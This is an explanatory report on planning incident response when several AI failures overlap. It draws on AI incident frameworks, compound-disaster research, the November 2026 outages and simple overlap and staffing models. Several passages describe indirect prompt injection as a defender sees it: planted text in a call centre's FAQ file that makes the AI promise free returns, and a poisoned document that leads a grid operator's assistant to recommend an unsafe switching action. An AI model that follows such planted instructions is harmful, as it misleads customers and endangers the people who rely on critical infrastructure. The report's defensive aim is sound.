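# Planning incident response for several simultaneous AI failures

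## What AI incident plans cover and where they assume one failure

Incident response means noticing that a computer system has gone wrong, limiting the damage, restoring service and learning from what happened. Security teams have done this for decades, mostly against intruders. AI widens the job because a model can cause harm while every server it runs on works normally. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, its misuse or a failure in the systems it runs on causes or threatens harm, and which needs an organised response.

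Labs and deployers do most of the responding to AI incidents. A lab develops frontier models, the most capable of their day, and usually serves them to customers over the internet. A deployer, such as a retailer with an AI call centre, builds on or works with a model, usually one that a lab supplies. Both prepare with playbooks, which are written procedures for responding to one kind of incident. Problems arise when incidents are concurrent, meaning that their responses overlap in time, whether or not the incidents are connected. The responses then need the same engineers and executives. There is little direct evidence on concurrent AI incidents, so planners have to draw heavily on disaster management, nuclear power, the electricity grid and ordinary software operations.

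### Four kinds of failure

Model misbehaviour occurs when a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions without an attacker causing it. In a hypothetical case from the *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) by Japan's AI Safety Institute, a firm fine-tunes (trains further) a supplier's model for a client. The training set accidentally includes some mislabelled data, and the client's assistant passes wrong instructions to a business partner.

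Misuse means people using a working model to do harm. A common example is a criminal using a model to write flawless phishing emails. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes this example. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, published the framework.

In an infrastructure compromise, an intruder gains access to the systems that train, store or serve a model, or to the accounts and data around it. The coalition's example is a real breach at the bank Capital One in March 2019. A former employee of Amazon's cloud business exploited a misconfigured firewall, obtained temporary credentials and copied personal data on more than 106 million people. The attack targeted ordinary cloud storage rather than a model, but models are kept in the same kind of storage and protected by the same kind of credentials.

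A provider outage is the loss or severe degradation of a model service, or of the cloud or network service beneath it. In the coalition's nearest example, an attacker floods an AI translation service with requests until it stops working. A power cut or a bad software update would also leave customers without the service.

The four can be hard to tell apart early on. In another of the institute's scenarios, an attacker hides an instruction in a call centre's file of frequently asked questions, and the AI starts telling every caller that returns are free. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants text for the model to read later instead of prompting it directly. It looks like misbehaviour to the staff on shift, but it is an infrastructure compromise because the attacker tampered with data. The institute also notes that staff often first detect an AI incident as a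 conventional cybersecurity incident and learn that the AI was involved only when they analyse it. So a team may well open the wrong playbook first.

Who can do something about each failure depends on where they sit. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, list different measures for providers, for deployers and for the targets of AI-enabled attacks, and the Coalition for Secure AI lists containment measures of its own. Sorted by kind of failure, they come out roughly like this:

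| Failure | What the lab can do | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaviour | Roll back to an earlier saved version, retrain, restrict what agents may do | Disable the affected feature, tighten filters, put a person in the loop |
| Misuse | Revoke a customer's access, limit request rates | Block abusive users of its own product; if it is the target, investigate and call law enforcement |
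| Infrastructure compromise | Isolate the servers that answer requests, freeze fine-tuning, replace keys | Cut compromised integrations, revoke its own credentials |
| Provider outage | Restore the service | Switch to a fallback, meaning a prepared substitute |

The last row is mostly inference. Gekker and colleagues name no measures for an outage, and the coalition's only measure is a bullet point under business continuity, "alternative system activation".

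No single framework covers all four kinds well. The standard American guide is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-61, revision 3. It uses a legal definition of an incident as something that jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority", or that breaks the law or a security policy. It covers only cybersecurity events, not power failures, and a model that gives bad advice without being attacked hardly fits. The AI Safety Institute defines an AI incident by the behaviour of the AI system, which includes misbehaviour but not a plain outage. The coalition lists phishing and malware generation among its incident types, but the scope statement at the back excludes both. A company that suffers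 an outage and a misbehaving model on the same day would therefore probably start with two plans written by different teams.

### The response cycle and the people in it

The 2012 edition of the NIST guide had a four-phase cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Revision 3 replaces it with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect correspond to preparation. Detect covers detection and analysis, Respond and Recover cover the third phase, and a category called Improvement covers lessons learned throughout. The coalition and the Japanese institute still organise their advice by the older phases.

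Nelson and colleagues explain the change by noting that when the old cycle was drawn up, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Now incidents are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so two are open at once on more days.

The call centre with the poisoned questions file shows what the phases involve.

*Prepare.* The Coalition for Secure AI wants the company to have an inventory of its production models with an owner for each, a decision on who may take one offline, and logs of prompts, outputs and the versions of its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model). Logs matter more than in ordinary computing because a model usually won't produce the same output twice from the same input, so an investigator who lacks the original output may never recover it.

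In the *detect and analyse* stage, someone notices the free returns, perhaps through monitoring or social media. Capital One, for example, learned of its breach from an outsider. Responders then triage the incident, quickly judging how severe it is, how far the damage reaches and which regulators may care.

*Contain.* Containment stops the incident from spreading. For systems like the call centre AI, which look up documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation), the coalition advises quarantining the data source. It advises resetting the memory of a model that has one, and disabling the tools of an agent, which can act through software. Responders should take forensic copies first, since containment can destroy evidence.

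*Eradicate and recover.* The team deletes the planted text, rebuilds the search index and tries the attack again to check that it fails. It then restores service in stages under closer monitoring.

To learn from an incident, the coalition recommends a blameless review within one or two weeks of resolution. Nelson and colleagues want lessons shared as soon as someone identifies them, which makes sense if recovery takes months.

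Nelson and colleagues describe many roles in incident response. Incident handlers verify the incident, collect evidence and limit the damage. Leadership allocates money and may decide on drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. Lawyers, press officers, system owners and outside suppliers also have roles. The coalition's sample matrix has only four roles. An incident commander, who directs the response to one incident, is accountable for declaring it, for taking a model offline and for the final report. AI engineers carry out those steps and run the technical investigation. Legal and compliance staff are accountable for what the company tells outsiders, and communications staff deliver those messages.

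### How a playbook is built

The coalition's template for a playbook has six parts:

- the incident type, with a clear description of the specific incident
- detection: which alerts and reporting channels reveal it
- triage and severity: how bad it is, and whom to notify
- containment steps, as a checklist
- eradication and recovery procedures
- a communication plan with messages approved in advance

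The framework includes six sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format that software can read and partly execute. In the prompt injection playbook, software scans user inputs, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns. If it finds one, the playbook calls for quarantining the session if the attack came through user input, filtering the retrieved document more strictly if it came through web content, and disabling the agent if it came through the configuration. Each response is followed by an alert to the security operations centre (the team that watches for attacks around the clock) and an entry in the incident log.

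The playbook's diagram is clear and quick to learn, but it has three branches and the responder follows only one. Although the playbook's title describes it as "multi-channel", the diagram doesn't cover an attacker who uses two channels together.

All six samples involve an attacker. They cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two attacks on agents' memory or knowledge base, manipulated product tags, and stolen cloud credentials. The coalition also recommends playbooks for bias and for drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy), but it supplies no sample for a model that misbehaves without being attacked, for customers who misuse a model that works correctly, or for an outage.

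Gekker and colleagues are gloomier, calling current response practices "fragmented and sometimes improvised". In their view, data leaks already fit established procedures, while attacks on a model's integrity, model theft, adversarial inputs and misalignment incidents fall largely outside them. This is expert judgement, not a survey of company plans, and the coalition's samples had already partly covered adversarial inputs. The criticism still holds for misalignment, which is close to what this section calls model misbehaviour. Gekker and colleagues ask for playbooks that organisations have validated in operation and adapted to each role in the supply chain. The experts they consulted ranked that work third for cost-effectiveness among the priorities they scored.

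The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between the US cybersecurity agency CISA and industry, published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, after testing its ideas in tabletop exercises. The playbook explains how companies and government can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It is not meant to be a company's internal response plan.

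### What Japan's AI Safety Institute adds

Conventional containment isolates units such as a server, an account or a network segment. The AI Safety Institute argues that AI systems are harder to divide this way, because a model, its data and the outside services it calls behave as a single unit and change while running. Responders who cannot find the faulty part switch off the whole system. To address this, the institute proposes rating every AI system on two scales.

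Observability is how well staff can monitor the basis of the system's decisions, its internal state and its data flows in real time. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour. Combining the two gives four states. Responders who have both can contain a fault quickly and locally. Those with only observability can watch the failure but cannot intervene, while those with only controllability can intervene but overreact because they cannot find the cause. The institute calls the state with neither "unmanaged".

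In practice, this means recording which documents a system retrieved and which tools an agent called, and building many small switches, such as ones that replace a model, cut off a single outside service, or block an agent from writing to its memory. It also requires a separate control channel, with higher privileges, that keeps working when the rest of the system malfunctions.

All this would help when two things fail together, arguably more than when one does. Good records let a team tell two causes apart, and small switches let it stop one part without disturbing another that is already under strain. But the proposal is a concept, and the institute's three scenarios are hypothetical. They contrast an unmanaged company with an ideal one, and none includes a measurement of how much damage the approach prevents. The institute's longer-term vision includes an "AI as an Incident Judge" that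 infers the cause of an incident and chooses the smallest sufficient containment, which would make the response itself depend on AI.

### Whether the frameworks provide for two incidents at once

The belief that incident plans assume one failure is right about the two AI frameworks and only half right about NIST's general guide.

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework has no provision on concurrent incidents. Its closest technical features are in CACAO playbooks, which can call other playbooks and run several steps in parallel. Each parallel step must finish before the workflow moves on, so one stalled step holds up the rest of the workflow. The AI Safety Institute comes closer, warning that a single anomaly can spread through an AI system in a chain reaction, and that an AI with several decision-making functions can become a single point of failure for a business. But each of its scenarios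 has one cause, and neither its basic concept nor its operating architecture includes a procedure for a second incident.

Nelson and colleagues plan for several incidents at once. They describe incident management as overseeing the responses to all incidents and shifting priorities and resources between them. Because resources are limited, they write, organisations should not handle incidents "on a first-come, first-served basis". They recommend tracking the status of every ongoing incident to see which ones need more people or a new strategy. They also recommend that large organisations with several response teams join them in one coordinated entity. Their recommendations on managing and mitigating incidents include no test for whether two incidents are connected, and no advice for when containing one makes the other worse.

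The single-failure assumption shows most clearly in four places.

The coalition's template starts with the incident type, and everything after it depends on that entry. NIST's guide also has responders categorise an incident by type, such as data breach or ransomware. A team facing two types of incident at once has two checklists and no guidance on how to interleave their steps.

Severity ratings also assume a single failure. The coalition has responders assign priority according to impact but gives no rule for revising the rating when something else fails. One of its sample playbooks has fixed scores (severity 75, impact 60), which cannot reflect other incidents happening at the same time. Nelson and colleagues handle this better because their criteria for how quickly to respond include resource availability, which changes when a second incident draws staff away.

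The guides cover command in even less detail. The coalition's matrix has one column for one incident commander. It doesn't specify whether the same person should run a second incident, or who decides if two commanders want the same engineer. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering a lead for each incident, but don't firmly recommend it. They place senior management above the leads in general terms. Emergency services have a dedicated post above incident commanders, called Area Command, which neither guide adopts.

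Containment is the last place where plans assume one failure, which is easy to miss because each step looks sensible alone. Rolling back to a safe earlier version of a model works if the stored versions are intact, but an infrastructure compromise puts that in doubt. Five of the coalition's six sample playbooks include an alert to a human team, and none has a branch for a team that is busy elsewhere. The coalition also encourages responders to use AI to gather data for triage, summarise evidence and draft reports. It warns that attackers may target such tools but does not mention that the tools may be down. A company whose response tools run on the same provider as its product would lose both in one outage. The institute's separate control channel and the NIST guide's recommendation to keep procedures ready for urgent jobs, such as redeploying the main login system, partly address these problems.

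### The case for keeping playbooks single

Single-failure playbooks are still reasonable. People read playbooks under stress, and they are more likely to use a short one written for a familiar situation. Short playbooks are also easier to train on, since a team can rehearse a one-page checklist in an afternoon. The coalition recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, each with a different type of scenario. Nelson and colleagues concede that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation, and advise organisations to consider documenting the most common types.

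The coalition's main taxonomy has 20 incident types, so writing one playbook for each is manageable. But 20 types make 190 possible pairs, not counting combinations of three or more. Most of those pairs will never occur, and a playbook for each pair would be out of date before anyone used it.

It therefore seems sensible to keep the playbooks as they are and add a rule for ranking open incidents, a named person to apply it, and a note in each playbook of what its containment steps rely on. These additions should be fairly easy to attach because CACAO playbooks can call one another. How much effort they deserve depends on how often incidents overlap. It is a reasonable guess that most incidents occur one at a time, but neither Nelson and colleagues nor the coalition supports it with a count, and the guess is safer if AI failures happen independently than if they share causes.

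## How separate AI failures come to happen together

Failures can overlap by chance or because something connects them. Climate scientists have studied such connections closely, since floods, droughts and storms often arrive together. They use the term "compound event" for a combination of hazards or drivers that together cause harm. A hazard is the damaging thing, such as a flood, and a driver is what causes it, such as a storm. In *A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events* (2020), Jakob Zscheischler and colleagues sorted compound events into four types and described the understanding and prediction of them as "still in its infancy".

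### Four types of compound event

The typology concerns weather and climate alone. The AI counterparts given here are extrapolations from it, and none describes a recorded incident.

In a preconditioned event, an earlier condition makes an ordinary hazard more damaging. *A typology of compound climate and weather events*, a set of slides by Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, gives the example of a "false spring". A warm winter and early spring bring trees into leaf ahead of time, and a late frost then damages the young leaves. This happened in the northeastern United States in May 2010, and some trees lost all their leaves.

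Bevacqua, De Michele and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Studying Diverse Types of Compound Weather and Climate Events*, estimated the size of a similar effect in farmland, using weather data and satellite measurements of leaf cover from 1981 to 2018. In their model, a very dry summer after a normal spring gave crops a 10% chance of extremely sparse growth (the worst 5% of cases). The chance rose to 30% after an exceptionally sunny spring, which can make plants grow early and use up the water in the soil, and to 50% if the summer was also hot. Forests, which have access to deeper water, showed no significant effect.

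Suppose a company switches off logging of its agents' actions while it moves to a new system. Nothing goes wrong for five weeks. Then an agent starts issuing wrong refunds. The team could normally trace this fault in an hour, but without the logs nobody can tell which customers it affected.

In a multivariate event, several drivers or hazards strike roughly the same place at roughly the same time, and no earlier weakness is needed. For example, one low-pressure system can drop heavy rain on two river catchments and also drive a storm surge onto the coast. A lab's launch of a new model could have a similar effect. On the same afternoon, a surge in demand could severely slow the service, customers could run into behaviour that testing missed, and people could start looking for ways around the new safeguards. The resulting outage, misbehaviour and misuse would have a single driver, although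 three different teams would probably handle them.

Temporally compounding events are successions of hazards. Zscheischler and colleagues give the example of Lago Maggiore, a lake on the Swiss-Italian border, where several bouts of heavy rain in a few weeks raised the water until it flooded. The individual hazards don't have to be extreme. Bevacqua and colleagues found that clusters of moderate rainfall often cause deep landslides in Portugal. Similarly, a team running AI systems might face an outage that keeps engineers up all night, a prompt injection attack three days later, and then a misbehaving agent, all within two weeks. Any one of these would be routine for a rested team.

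In a spatially compounding event, hazards in several connected places add up to one large impact. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can bring drought to North America, South Africa and northeastern Brazil in the same period, causing maize to fail in all three. A buyer who planned to make up for a shortfall in one region with maize from another then cannot do so. Bevacqua and colleagues found that crop failures in France and Germany are strongly correlated, which creates the same problem within Europe. A similar event could occur in AI if a lab updated a model on which a hospital, a bank and a retailer had all built agents, and the update made each agent misread dates. Each customer would have one small incident, but the lab would have to deal with all three, as would any outside response firm the customers shared.

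The four types in the typology can overlap, as its creators concede. The 2022 floods in Pakistan, for example, fit two of them. According to *Compound risk*, a page on the UN's disaster-reduction website PreventionWeb, a heatwave dried the soil and made it less able to absorb water before July and August brought nearly 190% of normal rainfall. The floods affected more than 33 million people. The disaster was preconditioned because the soil was already dry, and temporally compounding because the heatwave and the rains came one after the other. This ambiguity matters little when the types are used as prompts for scenarios, but it makes them a poor basis for statistics.

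### How trouble travels between systems

The typology sorts events by how hazards line up in time and space. A responder deciding where to cut a connection also needs to know how problems spread between systems. *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks* (Pescaroli and Alexander, 2018) is more helpful here. Pescaroli and Alexander wanted researchers to use the four terms in the title more precisely.

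Bahmani's *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises* summarizes the distinctions between four kinds of risk. Compound risk means that hazards occur together or in combination. Interacting risk means that one hazard physically causes another, as when an earthquake sets off a landslide. Interconnected risk comes from the dependencies that carry disruption between human, environmental and technological systems. In cascading risk, secondary emergencies grow at weak points in society or infrastructure, and the spreading disruption can become the main crisis.

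The terms carry over to AI fairly well. If an intruder steals credentials and uses them to poison a model's training data, the compromise directly causes the misbehaviour, so the risk is an interacting one. If a lab's outage halts a hospital's appointment system, the risk is interconnected. It becomes cascading if staff switch to paper and lose track of urgent patients, and the missed appointments do more harm than the outage did.

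Bahmani's 2026 preprint reviews 43 cascading disasters from 1980 to 2025. The severity of a cascade depended less on how many steps it had than on which critical functions failed and what depended on them. The review also found that connected systems lacked fallback capacity. These findings would suggest starting an AI dependency map from the few functions a company cannot lose, rather than from the longest chain of dependencies.

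However, only one person screened the studies for the review. It covers disasters that began with a natural hazard or an unintentional technical failure, and omits sabotage, terrorism and hazards that merely happened at the same time. It is therefore evidence about cascades, but not about attacks or coincidences.

### Five routes to an overlap

Together, the two schemes give three ways for AI incidents to overlap: coincidence, common cause and cascade. A common cause is one event or shared dependency that makes several systems fail together. In a cascade, one failure triggers the next.

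Planning for AI failures requires two more categories. Neither scheme covers attackers who exploit a failure already under way or stage one as a distraction, and neither separates out the failures that responders themselves trigger. Responder-triggered failures are arguably a kind of cascade, but they merit their own line in a plan because the planner chooses the response steps in advance and can change them.

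| Route | How the failures come to overlap | What a planner can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Neither failure affects the other, and nothing upstream produced both | How often each kind of incident occurs and how long its response lasts |
| Common cause | One event or shared dependency makes several systems fail | Which systems share a model version, cloud region, login service, data source or update schedule |
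| Cascade | One failure triggers the next | What each system needs from the others, and which functions have no fallback |
| Adversary | An attacker exploits one failure or stages it as a distraction | Which defences weaken during an outage, and what a criminal could plausibly ask of staff at that moment |
| Response | A step meant to contain or prevent one failure starts another | What each containment step, automatic switchover and urgent patch relies on and puts under strain |

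The right spending depends on why the failures happen together. Extra staff are a good response to failures that overlap by chance, which is also the only case where a planner can validly multiply the two failures' probabilities together. Staff help less when the failures have a common cause, such as a shared component, and it may be cheaper to stop the two systems from sharing it. A second AI supplier adds little protection if both suppliers rent from the same cloud provider.

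A single incident can combine an attack that exploits existing strain, a response that causes damage, and a cascade of further failures. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical electricity operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant to triage incidents. While the grid is under stress, an attacker corrupts a document source that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks plausible. A tired human operator, short of time, accepts it. The action puts more load on neighbouring systems, and other automated tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment. A playbook for prompt injection would cover the corrupted document but not the unsafe switching or the failures that follow it.

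### What combined hazards cost

Even if most AI incidents come one at a time, the overlapping ones could account for most of the harm. The best numbers on this come from floods. A 2026 study described by PreventionWeb found that more than 70% of European floods were compound, meaning they interacted with another hazard such as a drought, heatwave or windstorm. Compound floods caused on average 2.8 times the economic losses of standalone floods, and every flood in the costliest 1% was compound. Floods with two or more additional hazards increased by 186% between the 1980s and the 2010s, while standalone floods increased by 16%.

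If exactly 70% of floods are compound and these cost 2.8 times as much as other floods on average, they account for about 87% of all flood losses (1.96 / (1.96 + 0.3), where 1.96 is 0.7 × 2.8).

PreventionWeb's account omits the study's dataset and method, and there are at least three reasons to be careful with the figures. A big storm brings wind and surge as well as rain, so its size may explain both the extra hazards and the extra damage. The 2.8 therefore doesn't measure how much a country would save if the same hazards arrived separately. Modern records probably also include secondary hazards that older ones missed, which could explain part of the 186%. Finally, the strength of the finding about the costliest 1% depends heavily on how many floods are in that group. If there were only five, and 70% of all floods are compound, all five would be compound by chance about one time in six.

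The claim that combined failures cause extra harm is better supported when someone can describe the mechanism. PreventionWeb outlines a scenario based on Australia's fires and heatwaves of 2019–2020, in which heat, fire and smoke keep electricians from repairing damaged power lines just as demand for cooling peaks. Similarly, one AI failure could take down the service that a response team relies on for chat, logs or analysis while the team is trying to fix another.

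A modelling study of hurricanes, blackouts and heatwaves in Louisiana shows how quickly the odds of events coinciding can change. Under the climate of 1980–2005, an event like Hurricane Ida in 2021, with some 35 million customer-hours of blackout during extreme heat, would be expected about once in 278 years. Under a high-emissions scenario, it would be expected about once every 16 years by the end of the century, mostly because of worse heatwaves. Similarly, if attempts at AI misuse became more common, misuse would coincide with outages more often, even if outages became no more frequent.

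The figure of 2.8 describes European floods, and none of this evidence gives an equivalent multiplier for AI. A company would have no basis for applying 2.8 to its own expected losses. The floods do support giving combinations of failures more attention than their frequency suggests.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large organisations suffered technology failures within six days (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press, 2026). The article dates the Microsoft outage to 11 November, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) gives 12 November.

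| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 Nov | Microsoft 365, including Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot | Hidden software defect that appeared under load |
| 13 Nov | Network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which halted departures nationwide | Flood of messages between routers |
| 16 Nov | United Airlines' systems | Not stated |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase's transactions | Software bug |
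| 17 Nov | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | Internal update |
| 17 Nov | Sign-ins at the hotel group Marriott | "Technical issue" |
| 17 Nov | A classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, or patching (officials described it differently) |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them, and the companies also reported no evidence of either. Microsoft added that its outage was not caused by AI. These are the organisations' own accounts, but no public evidence contradicts them, so the week's outages look mostly like coincidence.

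Such a coincidence is also less surprising than it felt. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 40% of US technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in their basic systems. When disruptions are that frequent, several well-known companies will sometimes have them at the same time.

The typology fits the individual outages better, especially Microsoft's. The precondition was an existing defect in the gateway servers of Exchange Online, the company's email service. Microsoft lists three conditions that then combined: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had shifted to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft writes that this combination would have been within normal limits without the defect. Servers stopped responding, and the service automatically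 moved their traffic elsewhere. Because the defect appeared under load, this would have pushed the remaining servers towards the same failure.

Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that a Microsoft executive called the outage a "cascading failure". Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*, lists one safeguard, automated failover (the switch to backup capacity), among the contributing causes, and Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds another, a containment system that failed. The outage was therefore both preconditioned and multivariate in the climate scientists' terms, and it followed both the cascade and response routes. For businesses that had built Copilot into their work, it was also a provider outage, although no model had malfunctioned.

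Criminals exploited the outage, an example of the adversary route. *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes outage-themed messages sent to organisations in many sectors. iTnews' *Phishers quick to exploit extended M365 outage* explains that fake service notices threatened to delete "held" email unless the recipient clicked to restore it. The lure was plausible because many recipients really were missing email. Microsoft also lists its security product Defender among the affected services, so some customers may have had weaker protection than usual against the phishing. This was opportunism, with no sign that anyone staged an outage that week to distract from something else.

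Two unconnected incidents can overlap for responders even when the disruptions themselves do not. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that customers felt the disruption from 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday until 11:10 a.m. on Friday, but that Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 11:15 p.m. on Friday. The FAA's network became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. that Friday, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The whole ground stop happened after the Microsoft disruption had ended, but while Microsoft was still monitoring its systems and clearing the email backlog. An airline that relied on Outlook could have had both incidents open at once.

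The FAA's failure shows how a shared component can disrupt many sites at once. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports competing accounts of the cause. The agency said that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised 17 of its 22 centres for high-altitude traffic. It traced the problem to radar equipment in Texas and to a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. Earlier in November, the router's maker had said that the device worked as the installer had configured it.

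Each account implies a different permanent fix: new software, a different configuration, or more careful installation. Without waiting for the dispute to end, the FAA switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other routers of the same make and stopped installing new ones. That was a sensible response to a suspected common cause, since identical devices could fail in the same way.

Only the NSA's outage has an official link to AI, and the link is indirect. Goldstein recounts that AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, and that the NSA had told organisations to patch at once or go offline. The agency said that its network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to "come back up" as expected,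 and that this had happened at the NSA. The two statements are compatible if the maintenance consisted of patching. On Clayton's account, the outage followed the response route, because a precaution against attacks, rather than an attack, took down the network.

When organisations rush to install patches, they are more likely to fail together. Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, recalls letting patches "bake in" while other organisations found out whether they broke anything. Because of this delay, a bad patch hit only the early adopters. If every organisation installs a patch on the same day, a fault in it becomes a common cause of failure. But waiting has become dangerous too, as attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days. On the day of the NSA outage, US authorities urged organisations to install another patch, for an AI-found flaw in the Java language.

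Goldstein's list of causes for the November 2026 outages doesn't support treating this rush to patch as a background condition, like El Niño, that raised the odds of failure everywhere. The causes were a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. Most of these are changes to live systems, and the test was meant to prepare for failure, but nobody has shown that urgent patching led to any of them.

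The Associated Press also reported a real cyberattack, made public on 24 November, on an unclassified CIA system. It didn't connect the attack to the outages, but the attack is a reminder that an organisation may learn of an intrusion only after it has listed the week's incidents.

### Where the weather comparison fails

Unlike storms, attackers adapt to defences. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a Google report that found criminals using language models to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they fix. Publishing a patch therefore helps attackers find targets among those who haven't installed it, so one organisation's defence can raise another's risk. Historical frequencies are a weak guide to this risk, because an overlap that no attacker has exploited may become common once someone discovers that it works. Bahmani excluded deliberate acts, so the 43 cascades don't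 help in estimating how often attackers exploit such overlaps.

Software systems also share identical components. Two companies that call the same version of a model share the same flaw, whereas neighbouring valleys get similar but not identical rain and differ in soil and slope. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise in the AI supply chain can create "common-mode" risk, in which organisations that look independent fail in the same way. They add that shared models, data and automation can carry failures along paths that a map of physical connections would miss. Correlations estimated from weather would probably understate this risk. But identical faults are easier to repair than similar ones, because one fix can work for all of them. The FAA, for example, could apply the same change to more than 60 routers.

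The records are short as well. Bevacqua and colleagues had 38 years of weather records, and even that is little data for rare combinations. One study in the slides by Zscheischler and colleagues found that simultaneous extreme heat in three regions across the northern hemisphere was 22 times as likely during a particular pattern of the jet stream, but its four decades of data contained only three such events, two of them during the pattern. Labs have been serving frontier models to the public for only a few years, and they replace those models within months, so last year's failure rates describe systems that may no longer be running.

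## Estimating overlap and staffing for it

A company has to decide how many people to put on call, even though last year's failure rates may be a weak guide to next year's. Of the five routes to an overlap, coincidence is the easiest to estimate, because a planner can work from how often each kind of incident occurs. This estimate is a minimum, since the other four routes add to it.

### The chance of two incidents at once

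For each kind of incident, a planner needs λ (lambda), the average number that start in a year, and d, the average length of the response. The response usually outlasts the disruption, as it did in Microsoft's outage. Disaster researchers also count recovery time. *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* (Hochrainer-Stigler, Šakić Trogrlić and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Haiti, which was still recovering from its 2010 earthquake when Hurricane Matthew struck in 2016.

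Multiplying λ by d gives the average number of incidents of that kind in progress at any moment. The sum over all kinds is called ρ (rho). If incidents start independently and at a steady rate, and no incident slows the response to another, the number in progress follows a Poisson distribution:

P(n) = e^(−ρ) × ρⁿ ÷ n!

P(n) is the share of time with exactly n incidents open, e is about 2.718, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (0! is 1). The spread of the durations doesn't affect P(n), so an even mix of one-day and nine-day incidents gives the same result as incidents that all last five days.

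Here is an invented company:

| Kind of incident | Starts per year | Average response, days | Incident-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaviour | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Misuse campaign | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Infrastructure compromise | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Provider outage | 24 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Total | 43 | | 98 |

So ρ is 98/365, or 0.27. The company has no incidents open 76% of the time and one open 21% of the time. Two or more are open for about 11 days a year, and three or more for about one day.

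Those 11 days are a total, spread across separate periods. A new incident has a 24% chance of starting while another is open, so about 10 of the year's 43 incidents would reach a team that is already busy.

Outages make up more than half of the incidents but only 6 of the 98 incident-days, so they contribute little to the overlap. Misuse contributes the most. The company has two or more misuse campaigns open at once for over four days a year, which is longer than any two different kinds of incident overlap. A planner who checks only for clashes between different playbooks would miss the overlap among misuse campaigns.

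Shorter responses help as much as fewer incidents, because ρ depends only on λ times d. Cutting the average misuse response from five days to three would reduce the time with two or more incidents open from 11 days to about 7.

### Why the real figure is probably higher

The formula assumes that every incident gets a full team immediately. In practice, the same engineers work on overlapping incidents, so each incident takes longer. If this made every incident last twice as long, ρ would double to 0.54. The company would then have two or more incidents open for about 37 days a year instead of 11, and three or more for about 6 days instead of one.

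Doubling everything is pessimistic, because an incident that has the team to itself needn't slow down. A milder assumption is that one team does all the work and divides its time evenly among the open incidents. In that case, by queueing theory, the chance of having n or more incidents open is ρⁿ, which gives about 26 days a year with two or more and 7 with three or more. The figure for three or more is slightly higher than under doubling because each extra incident slows all the others further.

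The formula also assumes that incidents start independently. Suppose that once a year a single event, such as a faulty model update, starts three incidents together and each takes five days. This adds about five days a year with three incidents open, on top of the one day expected by chance. If the three had started independently, they would have raised that one day only to 1.4 days.

Disaster planners make the same simplification. Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues write that risk assessments still treat natural hazards mainly as independent, often by overlaying maps of single hazards. In their framework, this is valid only if nothing connects the hazards or the damage they do. An earthquake, for example, can crack a building and make it more vulnerable to a later flood. The Poisson formula has no term for such damage, or for a tired response team.

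### The beta-factor model

The standard way reliability engineers correct for shared causes is the beta-factor model. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, a fraction β (beta) of a component's failure rate comes from common causes, and the remaining 1 − β from random failures of that component alone. So if a component fails λ times a year, βλ of those failures also take down its partner.

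The correction matters most for fallbacks. Suppose the invented company's 24 outages come from two model suppliers, one of which is the fallback for the other. Each supplier has 12 six-hour outages a year, or 3 days of downtime in total.

| β | Time with both suppliers down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 35 minutes |
| 1% | 1.3 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours |

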